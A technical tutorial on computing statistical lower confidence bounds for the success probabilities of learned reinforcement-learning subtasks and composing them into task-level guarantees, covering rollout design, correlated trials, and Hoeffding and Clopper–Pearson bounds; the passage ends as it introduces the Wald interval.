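# Estimating the success probability of learned subtasks with statistical confidence bounds

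## What a subtask success probability is and what a task-level claim needs from it

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning produces policies through trial and error rather than by hand, and usually stores them in neural networks. Engineers cannot tell how often a policy will succeed by inspecting its network, so they run it and count successes. A rollout is one run of a fixed policy from a sampled starting state, and it counts as a success or a failure. The success probability, p, is the true chance that a rollout succeeds when starting states come from a stated distribution. The success rate is the fraction of observed rollouts that succeed. For example, 288 successes in 300 rollouts give a success rate of 0.96, but p may be higher or lower.

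Long tasks are hard to learn and test in one piece. An old engineering remedy is to split the task into subtasks, train and test a policy for each, and calculate the task's reliability from the reliability of the subtasks. This calculation would be easy if the subtasks' success probabilities were known, but they always have to be estimated, and the error in each estimate carries over into the claim about the task. Confidence bounds are the standard way to control that error.

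### The labyrinth and its high-level model

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea using a labyrinth of rooms. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach a goal in the bottom left with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and the run fails if the agent touches it. The labyrinth has 1,600 states, each a grid position and an orientation, and the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Every action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one, so even a well-trained policy may enter the lava.

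Twelve subtasks cover the labyrinth, and each takes the agent through one room. A subtask has entry conditions (the states from which it may begin), exit conditions (the states that count as finished), a time limit, and a policy. If the policy reaches an exit state in time, the next subtask begins from that state. Otherwise, the whole run fails. The exit states of one subtask must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry states of another, so the agent has the same choice of next subtasks whichever exit state it reaches.

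With this rule, a much smaller high-level model can replace the labyrinth. Each state of the model is roughly a doorway, meaning a group of labyrinth states from which the same subtasks can start. The actions are the subtasks, and choosing subtask c leads to the next doorway with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. A "meta-policy" chooses which subtask to run at each doorway. For a fixed route, the probability of reaching the goal is the product of the p_c along it.

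An optimiser can also use the model to find the smallest values of p_c under which some route still meets the target of 0.95. These values become the requirements for training. The shortest route runs straight down through the lava rooms and uses four subtasks. Partway through training, the requirements were 1.0 for two of them and about 0.97 for the other two (more exactly √0.95, or 0.975). A detour around the lava uses five subtasks at 0.99 each, which gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. At 0.98 each, the result would be only 0.904, so small errors in the estimates matter a lot.

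### The composition theorem

Write σ_c(s) for the chance that the policy of subtask c, started in entry state s, reaches an exit state within its time limit. The theorem that ties the model to the labyrinth then runs:

If σ_c(s) ≥ p_c for every subtask c and every entry state s of c, then the real system is at least as likely to complete the task as the model is to reach its goal.

If each p_c is a true lower bound on the subtask's success probability from every state where it might begin, the model's prediction is a true lower bound for the task. The proof follows a route room by room. The probabilities of the entry states at each handover are unknown, because they depend on how the previous policy leaves its room. But a policy that succeeds with probability at least p_c from each entry state also succeeds with at least that probability from any mixture of them. Multiplying these bounds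 along each route and adding the products for all routes that reach the goal gives the lower bound for the task.

Requiring a bound from every entry state seems severe, but it removes the need to assume that the subtasks succeed or fail independently of one another. Calculations that multiply average reliabilities need that assumption, and it can be badly wrong. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested it on pairs of language-model agents that hand work to each other, over 18,000 missions. When both agents were copies of one model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Assuming independence in such a case makes a backup look more useful than it is. In a chain of subtasks, the problem is that a policy's success can depend on where the previous policy ends. If a policy always succeeds from the left side of a doorway and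 succeeds 80% of the time from the right, a test that starts half its rollouts on each side gives about 0.9. But if the previous policy always comes out on the right, the actual success probability is 0.8, which is also the largest p_c that the theorem allows.

### What the published procedure puts into the theorem

The training procedure of Neary and colleagues picks the subtask furthest below its requirement and trains it for 50,000 steps. It then runs the subtask's policy 300 times, each time from a state drawn uniformly from the entry states, and enters the success rate into the model as if it were the lower bound. Once a subtask has used up 500,000 training steps, its latest success rate becomes the most the optimiser can require of it.

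This number differs from the one in the theorem in two ways. Uniform sampling estimates the average success probability over entry states, while the theorem concerns the lowest. The measured rate also often overestimates the true probability. A policy that succeeds from every entry state with probability exactly 0.99 will have fewer than three failures, and therefore a measured rate above 0.99, in about 42% of 300-rollout tests. A policy whose true p is 0.98 will have a measured rate of 0.99 or better in about 15% of such tests, but five policies with p = 0.98 are not enough for a system success probability of 0.95, as computed above.

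The paper acknowledges that its figures are "only rough estimates" of the true lower bound, particularly in a continuous version of the labyrinth, where each subtask has infinitely many entry states. It also mentions that Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray, could give a high-confidence range. The longer version, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), omits that remark from the corresponding passage. Applying the inequality to the pooled rollouts would in any case have given a range for the average success probability, and a range for the worst entry state needs more than that.

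They defend the rough estimates by pointing to the results. The task success that the model predicted during training closely matched the composed system's success rate, and the predictions led to sensible decisions. The subtask for the upper lava room needed a success probability of 0.97 but had reached 0.88 when its budget ran out, about 800,000 steps into training. The optimiser then switched to the five-room detour, and the estimated task success rose above 0.95 once the policies for that route were good enough. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and every run met the requirement by 1.4 million steps, according to these estimates. Training one policy for the whole labyrinth took about thirty million steps, but they call the comparison unfair because the single policy got no information about doorways.

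The 2023 experiments support the same conclusion. Using only camera-like images of its surroundings, the system trained the lava-room policy to an estimated success probability of 0.94. It predicted 0.91 for the whole task, four percentage points below the requirement, so it replanned. In the continuous version, where the agent rolls a ball, the composed system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy still had not after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues then rearranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths. For the last one, the model built a route using only policies trained elsewhere and predicted that it would meet the requirement, without any training or testing in the new labyrinth.

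How much this evidence supports depends on the use. For choosing a route, 300 rollouts were plenty. At a true p of 0.88 the success rate scatters with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so chance hardly explains a gap of nine, and the worst entry state can only be worse than the average. The final claim is another matter. The detour's requirements multiply to 0.951 against a target of 0.95, and that leaves no room at all for error in five estimates. The transfer experiment raises the stakes, because there the prediction stands in for testing. Agreement between two curves of success rates is good evidence that the model describes this labyrinth well. It does not turn the rates into lower bounds. (The procedure also re-estimates after every round of training, which brings a further problem that a later section takes up.)

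### Required probability and confidence

A task-level claim should include both a success probability and a confidence level, for example that the system completes the task with probability at least 0.95, at 99% confidence. Readers often confuse the two, partly because both are commonly 95%.

The 0.95 is a requirement on the system, and no amount of testing can make inadequate policies meet it. The 99% is the confidence in the measurement, which can be raised by running more rollouts or making a weaker claim about the system. Enough rollouts can establish with 99.9% confidence that a policy succeeds about 60% of the time, while five rollouts of a nearly flawless policy support only a very weak guarantee.

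Recent certification methods keep probability and confidence separate. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing policies under noise, the user sets a tolerable failure probability and a confidence level. The policy passes only if an upper bound on its failure probability, computed at that confidence level, is within the tolerable value. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) certifies performance on tasks the policy has not met before, so it needs three numbers: a performance threshold, the probability that the policy meets it on a new task, and the confidence in the whole statement. In both of these works 1 − δ is the confidence level, whereas in the labyrinth papers δ is the failure probability that the task specification tolerates, so 1 − δ is the required success probability, 0.95.

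### Rollouts as binomial trials

The usual statistical model is that of a biased coin. If every rollout succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the number of successes K in n rollouts follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts succeed. It may seem wrong to give a single p to a room that is easier from some doorway positions than from others. There is no difficulty as long as each rollout draws its starting state afresh from the same distribution, because before the draw every rollout has the same chance of success, namely the average over that distribution. This is standard practice in robotics. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, treats each rollout as an independent trial of this kind. In its real-world tests an operator resets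 and randomises the scene before every run.

A one-sided lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of p. It is a number L, computed from the rollouts by a rule fixed in advance, such that Pr(L ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α for any true p. The error allowance α is the largest accepted chance that L exceeds p. With α = 0.05, L exceeds p in at most 5% of repeated tests, whereas the raw success rate in the example above exceeded p in 42%.

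A one-sided bound is enough because the composition theorem requires only lower bounds, and a policy that performs better than its bound does no harm. A two-sided 95% interval normally splits its 5% chance of error between overestimating and underestimating the success rate. A one-sided 95% bound allows the full 5% for overestimating, so it can be somewhat closer to the success rate for the same number of rollouts.

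If a subtask succeeds in 297 of 300 rollouts, the standard exact method gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.974 on its success probability. For five rooms with that record, the lower bounds multiply to about 0.88, which doesn't yet account for how confident we can be that all five bounds hold at once. The observed success rates of 0.99 per room, multiplied together, would have met the labyrinth's requirement.

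### What 95% confidence means

The 95% in the last result describes the procedure that produced the bound. In the theory behind confidence bounds, it does not mean there is a 95% chance that p is at least 0.974, because the policy's p is a fixed number, and so is 0.974 once someone has computed it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, a critique of how people use these intervals, distinguishes the procedure, which is random because the data are random, from the fixed interval it yields on one occasion. A laboratory that computes a thousand such bounds, each for a different policy, should expect at most about fifty to be too high, and it cannot tell which ones from the bounds alone. A method's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which its statement is true. For a valid 95% method, the coverage is at least 95% at every possible value of p.

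Trained people get this wrong too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found the misreading widespread. Another common error is to treat the interval as a forecast of the next experiment's result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* shows that when two studies are equally precise, the second study's estimate falls inside the first one's 95% interval only 83% of the time.

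Bayesian methods give a probability distribution for p itself, so they can state the probability that p exceeds a given value. They require a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. *Memory Without Curation* uses a prior that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. For 297 successes in 300 trials, this puts 95% of the probability above roughly 0.974, almost exactly where the confidence bound falls. Unlike the confidence bound, which needs no prior, the Bayesian result is only as reliable as the prior it uses.

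Both depend on the coin model, and neither the 95% nor the prior accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the stated confidence holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds. The calculation will give 0.974 even if the policy changed halfway through the test, the rollouts influenced one another, or the starting states were easier than those the previous subtask leaves behind.

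## Collecting rollouts that count as evidence

The binomial model assumes that rollouts are independent and have an equal chance of success, and whether they do depends on how the tester runs them. To meet these assumptions, the tester freezes the policy, fixes the success test, time limit and distribution of starting states, draws each starting state independently, and counts every run. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend writing a plan before the first rollout that includes the rule for sampling starting states and the number of rollouts. Anyone can then check whether the tester changed the rules after seeing some results.

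### The test procedure

The policy has to stay the same throughout the test, because p is the success probability of a single policy. Freezing the network's weights may not be enough, because many policies rescale their inputs using running averages, and the policy changes if these keep updating. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, froze the averages along with the networks when they reused trained robot policies in a new task. Policies also often take some random actions during training, and this exploration noise can change their success probability.

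Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, report that three simulated robots reached their goal in 90 of 90 attempts. For 90 independent rollouts of one policy, the 95% lower bound would be about 0.967. But the robots' networks kept learning over the 30 rounds, language models revised their policies between rounds, and the starting positions never changed. Dong and colleagues call the results "correlated robot-round records" and treat them as descriptive. This is right because no single policy produced the 90 successes, so there is no single p to bound. A changing policy usually makes the success rate rise or fall during the test, but when there are no failures, only something like the completion times could reveal the change.

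The success test must also stay the same, or the count will mix different events. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot poured the ice, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them thought it had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else do the scoring, which makes gaps in the criteria easier to notice. If two people often disagree when scoring the same recordings, the test was too vague.

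A success test can be applied consistently and still measure the wrong thing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, describes a benchmark that only checks whether an object is within 3 cm of its goal, whatever its orientation. It also describes a simulated handover whose 94% success rate includes runs where the object passed through the giving hand. When subtasks are chained, the success test should be the subtask's exit conditions, so that every success leaves a state from which the next subtask can start. If the test is looser, the subtask's own data will look fine and the failures will appear in the next subtask.

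Fixing the distribution of starting states ensures that all the rollouts estimate the same average success probability. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five arrangements of the shirt, and measured success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the first policy must have succeeded in three of its ten runs from the other two. A tester who chose arrangements during testing could have measured a success rate of 100% for that policy by using only the first three arrangements, or 30% by using only the other two.

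The distribution includes the surroundings as well as the objects. After reorganising their lab, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran the first policy eight more times, from four of the same arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those arrangements, but it failed all eight new ones. If its success probability had still been 0.65, this would happen about once in 4,400 such tests. Repeating a few reference starts at the beginning and end of a test is a way to catch a shift like this with few extra runs.

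Each starting state should be drawn independently of earlier draws and results. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, so the paper recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence. Slow changes in the environment are also a problem, as in Vincent and colleagues' example of a test that continues through sunset. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on real hardware, testers alternated between anonymously labeled policies within one session so that changes in lighting and motor temperature affected all of them. With a single policy, the tester has to hold the lighting constant or vary it randomly between rollouts.

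Dependent results tend to cluster. At a success rate of 0.9, two consecutive independent rollouts have the same result 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a much higher figure suggests that the rollouts are dependent.

Testers often fix the share of each type of start, for example 50 rollouts with a new object and 50 with new lighting, where independent draws might have given 55 and 45. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, fixing the shares has a negligible effect if each type gets enough rollouts. When testing a single policy, this is usually harmless if the shares match the stated distribution, because the number of successes then varies slightly less than the binomial model predicts.

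Finally, every run has to count, including crashes and timeouts. Nouri and colleagues trained a policy to place one cube on top of another, and it succeeded in 322 of the 385 runs that reached it. Of the 63 failures, 46 were timeouts. Leaving those out would raise the success rate from 83.6% to 95%, but that would be the rate only among runs that finish in time, and a chain of subtasks needs each one to finish in time. If the log lists more runs started than scored, some were dropped. When the cause of a crash is unclear, it is safe to score the run as a failure because this can only lower the bound.

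Stopping once the results look good also leaves runs out, because the failures that would have followed are never counted. A later section covers methods that allow early stopping. Many robotics papers have a more basic problem, which is that they don't report the number of runs, and nobody can compute a bound without it. This is true of 19 of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. Among the papers that give a count for each condition, the median is 15 runs.

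### Average and worst entry states

Following all five steps gives a valid bound on the average success probability over the chosen starting states, but the composition theorem requires a bound for every entry state.

Suppose a subtask has 50 entry states, and its policy always succeeds from 49 of them and always fails from the last. If entry states are sampled uniformly, p is 0.98, and 300 rollouts would typically include about six failures and give a 95% lower bound of about 0.96. This bound is correct for the average over entry states. But the success probability from the worst state is zero, and if the previous subtask always ends in that state, the task always fails.

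In 300 rollouts, each starting state comes up about six times, so the tester could group the results by starting state and find one that fails every time. A test of 30 rollouts would miss that state about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰) and produce a perfect score.

With a finite number of entry states, the tester can bound the success probability p for each one separately. Showing that p is at least 0.95 at 95% confidence takes 59 rollouts without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Fifty states would take 2,950 rollouts, and more for 95% confidence that all 50 bounds are correct. With continuous positions, the tester can't bound p for every state without further assumptions, such as that nearby states have similar success probabilities.

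Even rough knowledge of how often the previous subtask ends in each entry state can limit the failure probability. Suppose the previous subtask is at most five times as likely as uniform sampling to end in any given entry state. Each state then contributes at most five times as much to the failure probability as it did in the test, so an average failure probability of 0.02 becomes at most 0.10. In the example above, a previous subtask that always ends in the bad state is 50 times as likely to end there as uniform sampling. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

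### Starting states handed over by the previous subtask

Another option is to sample starting states from the handover itself: run the earlier subtasks, keep the states in which they succeed, and start the next subtask from those. This measures the chance that a subtask succeeds given that the earlier ones did. For three subtasks,

Pr(all succeed) = Pr(1 succeeds) · Pr(2 succeeds | 1 did) · Pr(3 succeeds | 1 and 2 did)

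This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't require independence or a bound for every entry state. However, the numbers hold only for this chain. If engineers retrain subtask 1 or put a different subtask before subtask 2, the handover changes and the tester has to measure again, whereas a bound for every entry state would still hold.

Nouri and colleagues measured success both ways. In their simulation, a robot arm reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it, with a separate policy for each subtask. To train each later policy, they ran the previous one 500 times, saved the simulator's state whenever it succeeded, and started training from those states. They repeated the process with 15 random seeds, which gave 15 sets of policies, and ran each set from the same 30 cube positions.

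| Subtask | Reached | Succeeded | Rate in the chain | Standalone rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 450 | 430 | 0.956 | 0.978 |
| Grasp | 430 | 392 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Lift | 392 | 386 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Product | | | 0.858 | 0.907 |

The rates in the chain multiply to 0.858, which necessarily equals the share of runs in which the whole chain succeeded, because 430/450 × 392/430 × 386/392 = 386/450. Comparing them with the standalone rates is more informative. Each rate differs from its standalone counterpart by less than 0.03, which Nouri and colleagues consider consistent with limited loss at the handovers. But the product of the standalone rates implies a failure probability of 9.3%, and the chain failed in 14.2% of runs, about 1.5 times as often.

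It isn't clear that the handovers caused this. Reaching comes first, so no handover precedes it, yet its rate fell by 0.022, almost as much as the 0.028 for grasping. Chance or the particular 30 cube positions could explain both differences. Individual seeds varied more. In one, reaching succeeded in 24 of 30 standalone runs (0.800) and 22 of 30 runs in the chain (0.733), a difference of two runs. In another, only 0.700 of grasps succeeded after a successful reach.

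A handover can also fail because of how the previous subtask succeeded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a robot that must pick up a hook, use it to pull a block closer and then pick up the block. Many grips on the hook count as success for the first subtask, but some leave the robot unable to reach the block. The composition theorem's rule on exit states excludes such grips, but the engineer has to write exit conditions strict enough to satisfy that rule.

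Language-model agents have a similar problem. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks made of connected steps. Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, 92.1% succeeded as a whole on the smallest tasks, but only 65.7% did on the largest. Some of this gap is unfinished work, since these runs could miss up to 20% of their goals. But in the social-media environment, later steps also rejected results that agents had copied correctly from successful scripts, 3.4% of the time in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest.

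### Correlated rollouts

Rollouts that share a scene, an operator or a training seed tend to succeed or fail together. They contain less information than the same number of independent rollouts, so a binomial lower bound computed from them will exceed the true success probability more often than its confidence level allows.

The loss is easy to calculate for groups of equal size. Suppose a test has m rollouts in each of several scenes, and let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts in the same scene, so that 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always have the same result. Each result has variance p(1 − p). The sum of the m results in one scene has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, which add up to

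m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent rollouts would give only m · p(1 − p). The variance is therefore larger by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of rollouts n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), each policy ran five times in each of eight environments, making 40 trials. The study reports average scores, but the same design is common for counting successes. If ρ were 0.25, the 40 trials would be equivalent to 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 20 independent ones, and if ρ were 1, to eight. The 95% lower bound is about 0.79 for 36 successes in 40 independent trials, but about 0.72 for 18 in 20, the same success rate. The bound based on the effective sample size is approximate, because ρ has to be estimated from the data. Running one trial in each of 40 environments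 would avoid the problem, although moving a robot 40 times may take more effort than it saves.

Nouri and colleagues report 450 runs, 30 for each of 15 seeds, with an overall success rate of p = 0.858. The variance of one result is therefore 0.858 × 0.142 ≈ 0.122. If all the runs had been independent, the seeds' success rates would have had a standard deviation of about √(0.122/30) = 0.064, but the actual figure was 0.103. The variance of the overall average is therefore about 0.103²/15 ≈ 0.00071, which gives an effective sample size of about 0.122/0.00071 ≈ 172. The implied ρ is less than 0.06, but with 30 runs per seed, even that reduces the effective sample size by more than half. The true figure may be lower than 172, because all the seeds used the same 30 cube positions and a difficult position could affect every seed.

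Each seed also produces a different set of policies, so the 0.858 is an average over training runs, and someone who wants to deploy one set has only 30 rollouts of it. Two of the 15 sets succeeded in all 30. Thirty successes in 30 rollouts give a 95% lower bound of about 0.905, but this bound is too optimistic for a set chosen because it scored perfectly.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists shared setups, operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation in robot tests. To check for any of these, one can group the rollouts by session, operator or scene and test whether success rates differ between groups by more than the binomial model predicts. This check and the standard corrections are weak with only a few groups, so it is better to plan for many small groups from the start.

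### Learned value functions

Reinforcement learning often produces an estimate of success as a by-product. A value function is a network that predicts how much reward a policy will collect from a given state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the prediction is an estimated success probability, and it takes no rollouts to compute. Agia uses such predictions to plan sequences of robot subtasks. A second learned model predicts the state after each subtask. The planner multiplies the predicted success probabilities along the sequence and picks the actions with the highest product.

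This works well for planning. On two simulated tasks, the planner succeeded almost as often as one that tried out its candidate plans in the simulator, and was about 10,000 times faster. The predicted success rates were also close to the actual ones. But the predictions can be far too high in states unlike those seen in training. When some objects were stacked or tipped over in ways that did not appear in the policies' training, the planner did much better after Agia added a filter to discard plans with uncertain predictions.

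A value function cannot replace rollouts, because its predictions lack the guarantee of a confidence bound, which exceeds p with probability at most α. Planning makes overestimates more likely, since a planner that seeks the highest prediction tends to find states where the prediction is too high. The network has also learned from runs of earlier versions of the policy, and a later section covers reusing training data. Value functions are still useful for finding weak entry states that deserve more rollouts, but those rollouts must stay out of the average because the tester chose their entry states for being difficult.

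### Correcting simulated rollouts with real ones

Simulated rollouts are easy to collect, and the binomial model applies to them too, but they measure the success probability in the simulator. Running more of them makes that estimate more precise, but the probability on hardware may be different. A later section covers the Warthog, a robot vehicle whose simulated performance did not carry over to hardware. Results can also differ between simulators. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and about half as often in another, which used lower friction.

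Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run the policy on hardware in n situations and in a simulated copy of each, and then run N more simulations. The difference between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs estimates the simulator's bias. In the simpler version of their method,

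estimated real score = average of the N extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

They tested this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and places them at a target. They had about 120 real objects and used 60 at a time for the paired real and simulated trials. Each object's score was an average over several positions and gave partial credit for a grasp, so the results are not success probabilities. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its average score was 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in the paired simulations, so the simulated average was 0.058 too low. The average over another 700 simulated objects was 0.174, which the correction raises to 0.232.

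The 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from an average width of 0.187, with 60 real objects alone, to 0.16. They estimate that this reduced the number of hardware runs needed for an interval that narrow by over 25%. For a second policy, with up to 2,100 extra simulations, the reduction was a little over 20%.

More simulations cannot improve the estimate indefinitely. Its variance is roughly

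Var(real − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, but the first depends only on the number of pairs and how well the simulator predicts individual results. Using real runs alone gives a variance of Var(real)/n, so simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores. For the tomato policy, the variance was 0.054 for the differences and 0.104 for the real scores.

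The guarantee also assumes that the pairs and the extra simulations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a public library of 3D models and removed those unlike their real ones, so their experiment met this assumption only approximately. Choosing the easiest objects for the hardware runs would violate it completely.

In a third experiment, the simulations brought no improvement. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, and the differences between them had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores alone. The policy's average real score was 0.983, which left little variation to predict. Subtasks in a long chain often have similarly high success rates. The outcomes of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time have a variance of only about 0.01, and simulation can reduce the number of real runs needed to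 evaluate it only by predicting which runs will fail.

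## Computing a lower bound from a fixed number of rollouts

Several methods give a lower bound on p from k successes in n valid rollouts. For 100 successes in 100 rollouts, their bounds at 95% confidence range from 0.878 to 1, and not all of them are valid. The choice of method matters even more in a chain of subtasks, where five bounds of 0.878 multiply to 0.52 and five of 0.970 multiply to 0.86.

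### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest valid method subtracts a margin from the success rate. It uses an inequality that Masashi Okamoto proved for success counts in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding later extended to averages of other quantities. If p̂ is the success rate in n independent rollouts, then

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The proof starts from a general fact: a positive quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Apply this to e^(λn(p̂ − p)), where λ is any positive number. This quantity reaches e^(λnε) exactly when p̂ − p reaches ε. Because the rollouts are independent, its average is a product of n factors, one per rollout. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), which follows from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. So

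Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − nλε)

Setting λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

To get a lower confidence bound, set e^(−2nε²) equal to the error allowance α and solve for ε:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

L exceeds p only if the observed success rate exceeds p by more than the margin, which happens with probability at most α. For α = 0.05 and n = 100, the margin is 0.122, so 100 successes give a lower bound of 0.878 and 97 successes give 0.848.

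*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the two-sided version, which has ln(2/α) in place of ln(1/α), so its margin is wider.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's method of 1934 works with the binomial distribution directly. For any candidate value of p, one can calculate the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one. If that chance is below α, the candidate is too low to be a reasonable explanation of the data. The lower bound is the value at which the chance equals α:

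Pr(K ≥ k | p = L) = α

If a policy succeeds in 97 of 100 rollouts, the 95% lower bound on its success probability p is 0.924, the value at which the chance of at least 97 successes is 5%. That chance is 3.7% at p = 0.92 and 7.4% at p = 0.93.

The bound is valid because the chance of k or more successes rises with p. L can therefore exceed the true p only if the tester observes a count so high that the policy had a probability below α of achieving at least that many successes. Observing any such count means reaching the smallest of them, which also has probability below α, so L exceeds the true p with probability below α.

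Solving the equation takes a single call to a statistics library, because the binomial tail is related to the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

L = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

In Python's SciPy library, `beta.ppf(0.05, 97, 4)` returns 0.924. With no successes, the bound is 0. With no failures, the chance of the observed result is simply pⁿ, so Lⁿ = α and

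L = α^(1/n)

For 100 successes in 100 this is 0.05^(1/100), or 0.970.

Many statistics packages return a two-sided interval by default. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval uses only half the error allowance, so it is 0.964 for 100 successes in 100 rollouts. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound. Some printed formulas are also wrong. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) swap the two ends of the Hoeffding interval in *What Are the Odds?*, and Budde and colleagues point out reversed inequality signs in the proceedings version of their paper. Checking that 100 successes in 100 rollouts give a one-sided 95% bound of 0.970 will catch most errors of this kind.

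After a perfect score, no valid rule that uses only the success count can give a higher lower bound than the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method. Suppose a rule gave a bound of 0.98 after 100 successes in 100 rollouts. A policy with p = 0.975 gets a perfect score in 8% of tests, so the bound would be too high in at least 8% of tests, more than the 5% allowed. The same argument rules out any bound above 0.970, and it extends to lower counts if the bound never decreases as the number of successes increases. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use the equivalent upper bound on the failure probability and note that no method can improve on Clopper–Pearson without adding randomness.

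### Why Hoeffding's bound is loose near 1

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every success rate because the proof assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4. Outcomes have that variance when p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is 25 times smaller. The inequality doesn't account for how little a good policy's measured success rate varies from test to test.

After 100 successes in 100 rollouts, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.878, which is far more conservative than the tester required. A policy with that success probability would get a perfect score in only about two of every million such tests, while the tester was willing to accept an error in one test out of 20.

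When every rollout succeeds, the ratio of Hoeffding's margin to the Clopper–Pearson margin grows with the number of rollouts, n. Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n, while the Clopper–Pearson margin shrinks roughly as 1/n. With 100 rollouts, the margins are 0.122 and 0.030, a ratio of about 4. With 10,000, they are 0.012 and 0.0003, a ratio of about 41.

The labyrinth's detour required a success probability of 0.99 from each of five policies. If a policy succeeded in all 300 rollouts, its Clopper–Pearson lower bound would be 0.990, just enough for one room, but its Hoeffding bound would be only 0.929. With 297 successes in each of the five rooms, the product of the Hoeffding bounds is 0.66, compared with the earlier 0.88 from Clopper–Pearson.

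Bennett's inequality is the best known of those that take the variance into account, but it requires knowing the variance, which depends on the unknown p. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that using the largest possible variance, 1/4, always gives a worse bound than Hoeffding's. Budde and colleagues advise against ever using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities and recommend Clopper–Pearson instead.

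The one advantage of Hoeffding's inequality for pass-or-fail tests is that the rollouts don't need equal chances of success. If a tester runs two rollouts from each of 50 entry states, the number of successes doesn't follow a binomial distribution, but the inequality still gives a valid bound on the average success probability over those states. It is mainly used, though, for scores that are not simply pass or fail.

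### Wald, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Most published error bars on success rates come from other methods. This table compares their 95% lower bounds with the two above.

| Method | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 | At least 95% coverage for every p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.848 | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.970 | 0.924 | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.971 | 0.925 | No |
| Wilson | 0.974 | 0.927 | No |
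| Wald | 1.000 | 0.942 | No |

The Wald interval is the textbook formula. It treats the success rate as normally distributed and estimates its standard deviation from the data:

L = p̂ − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

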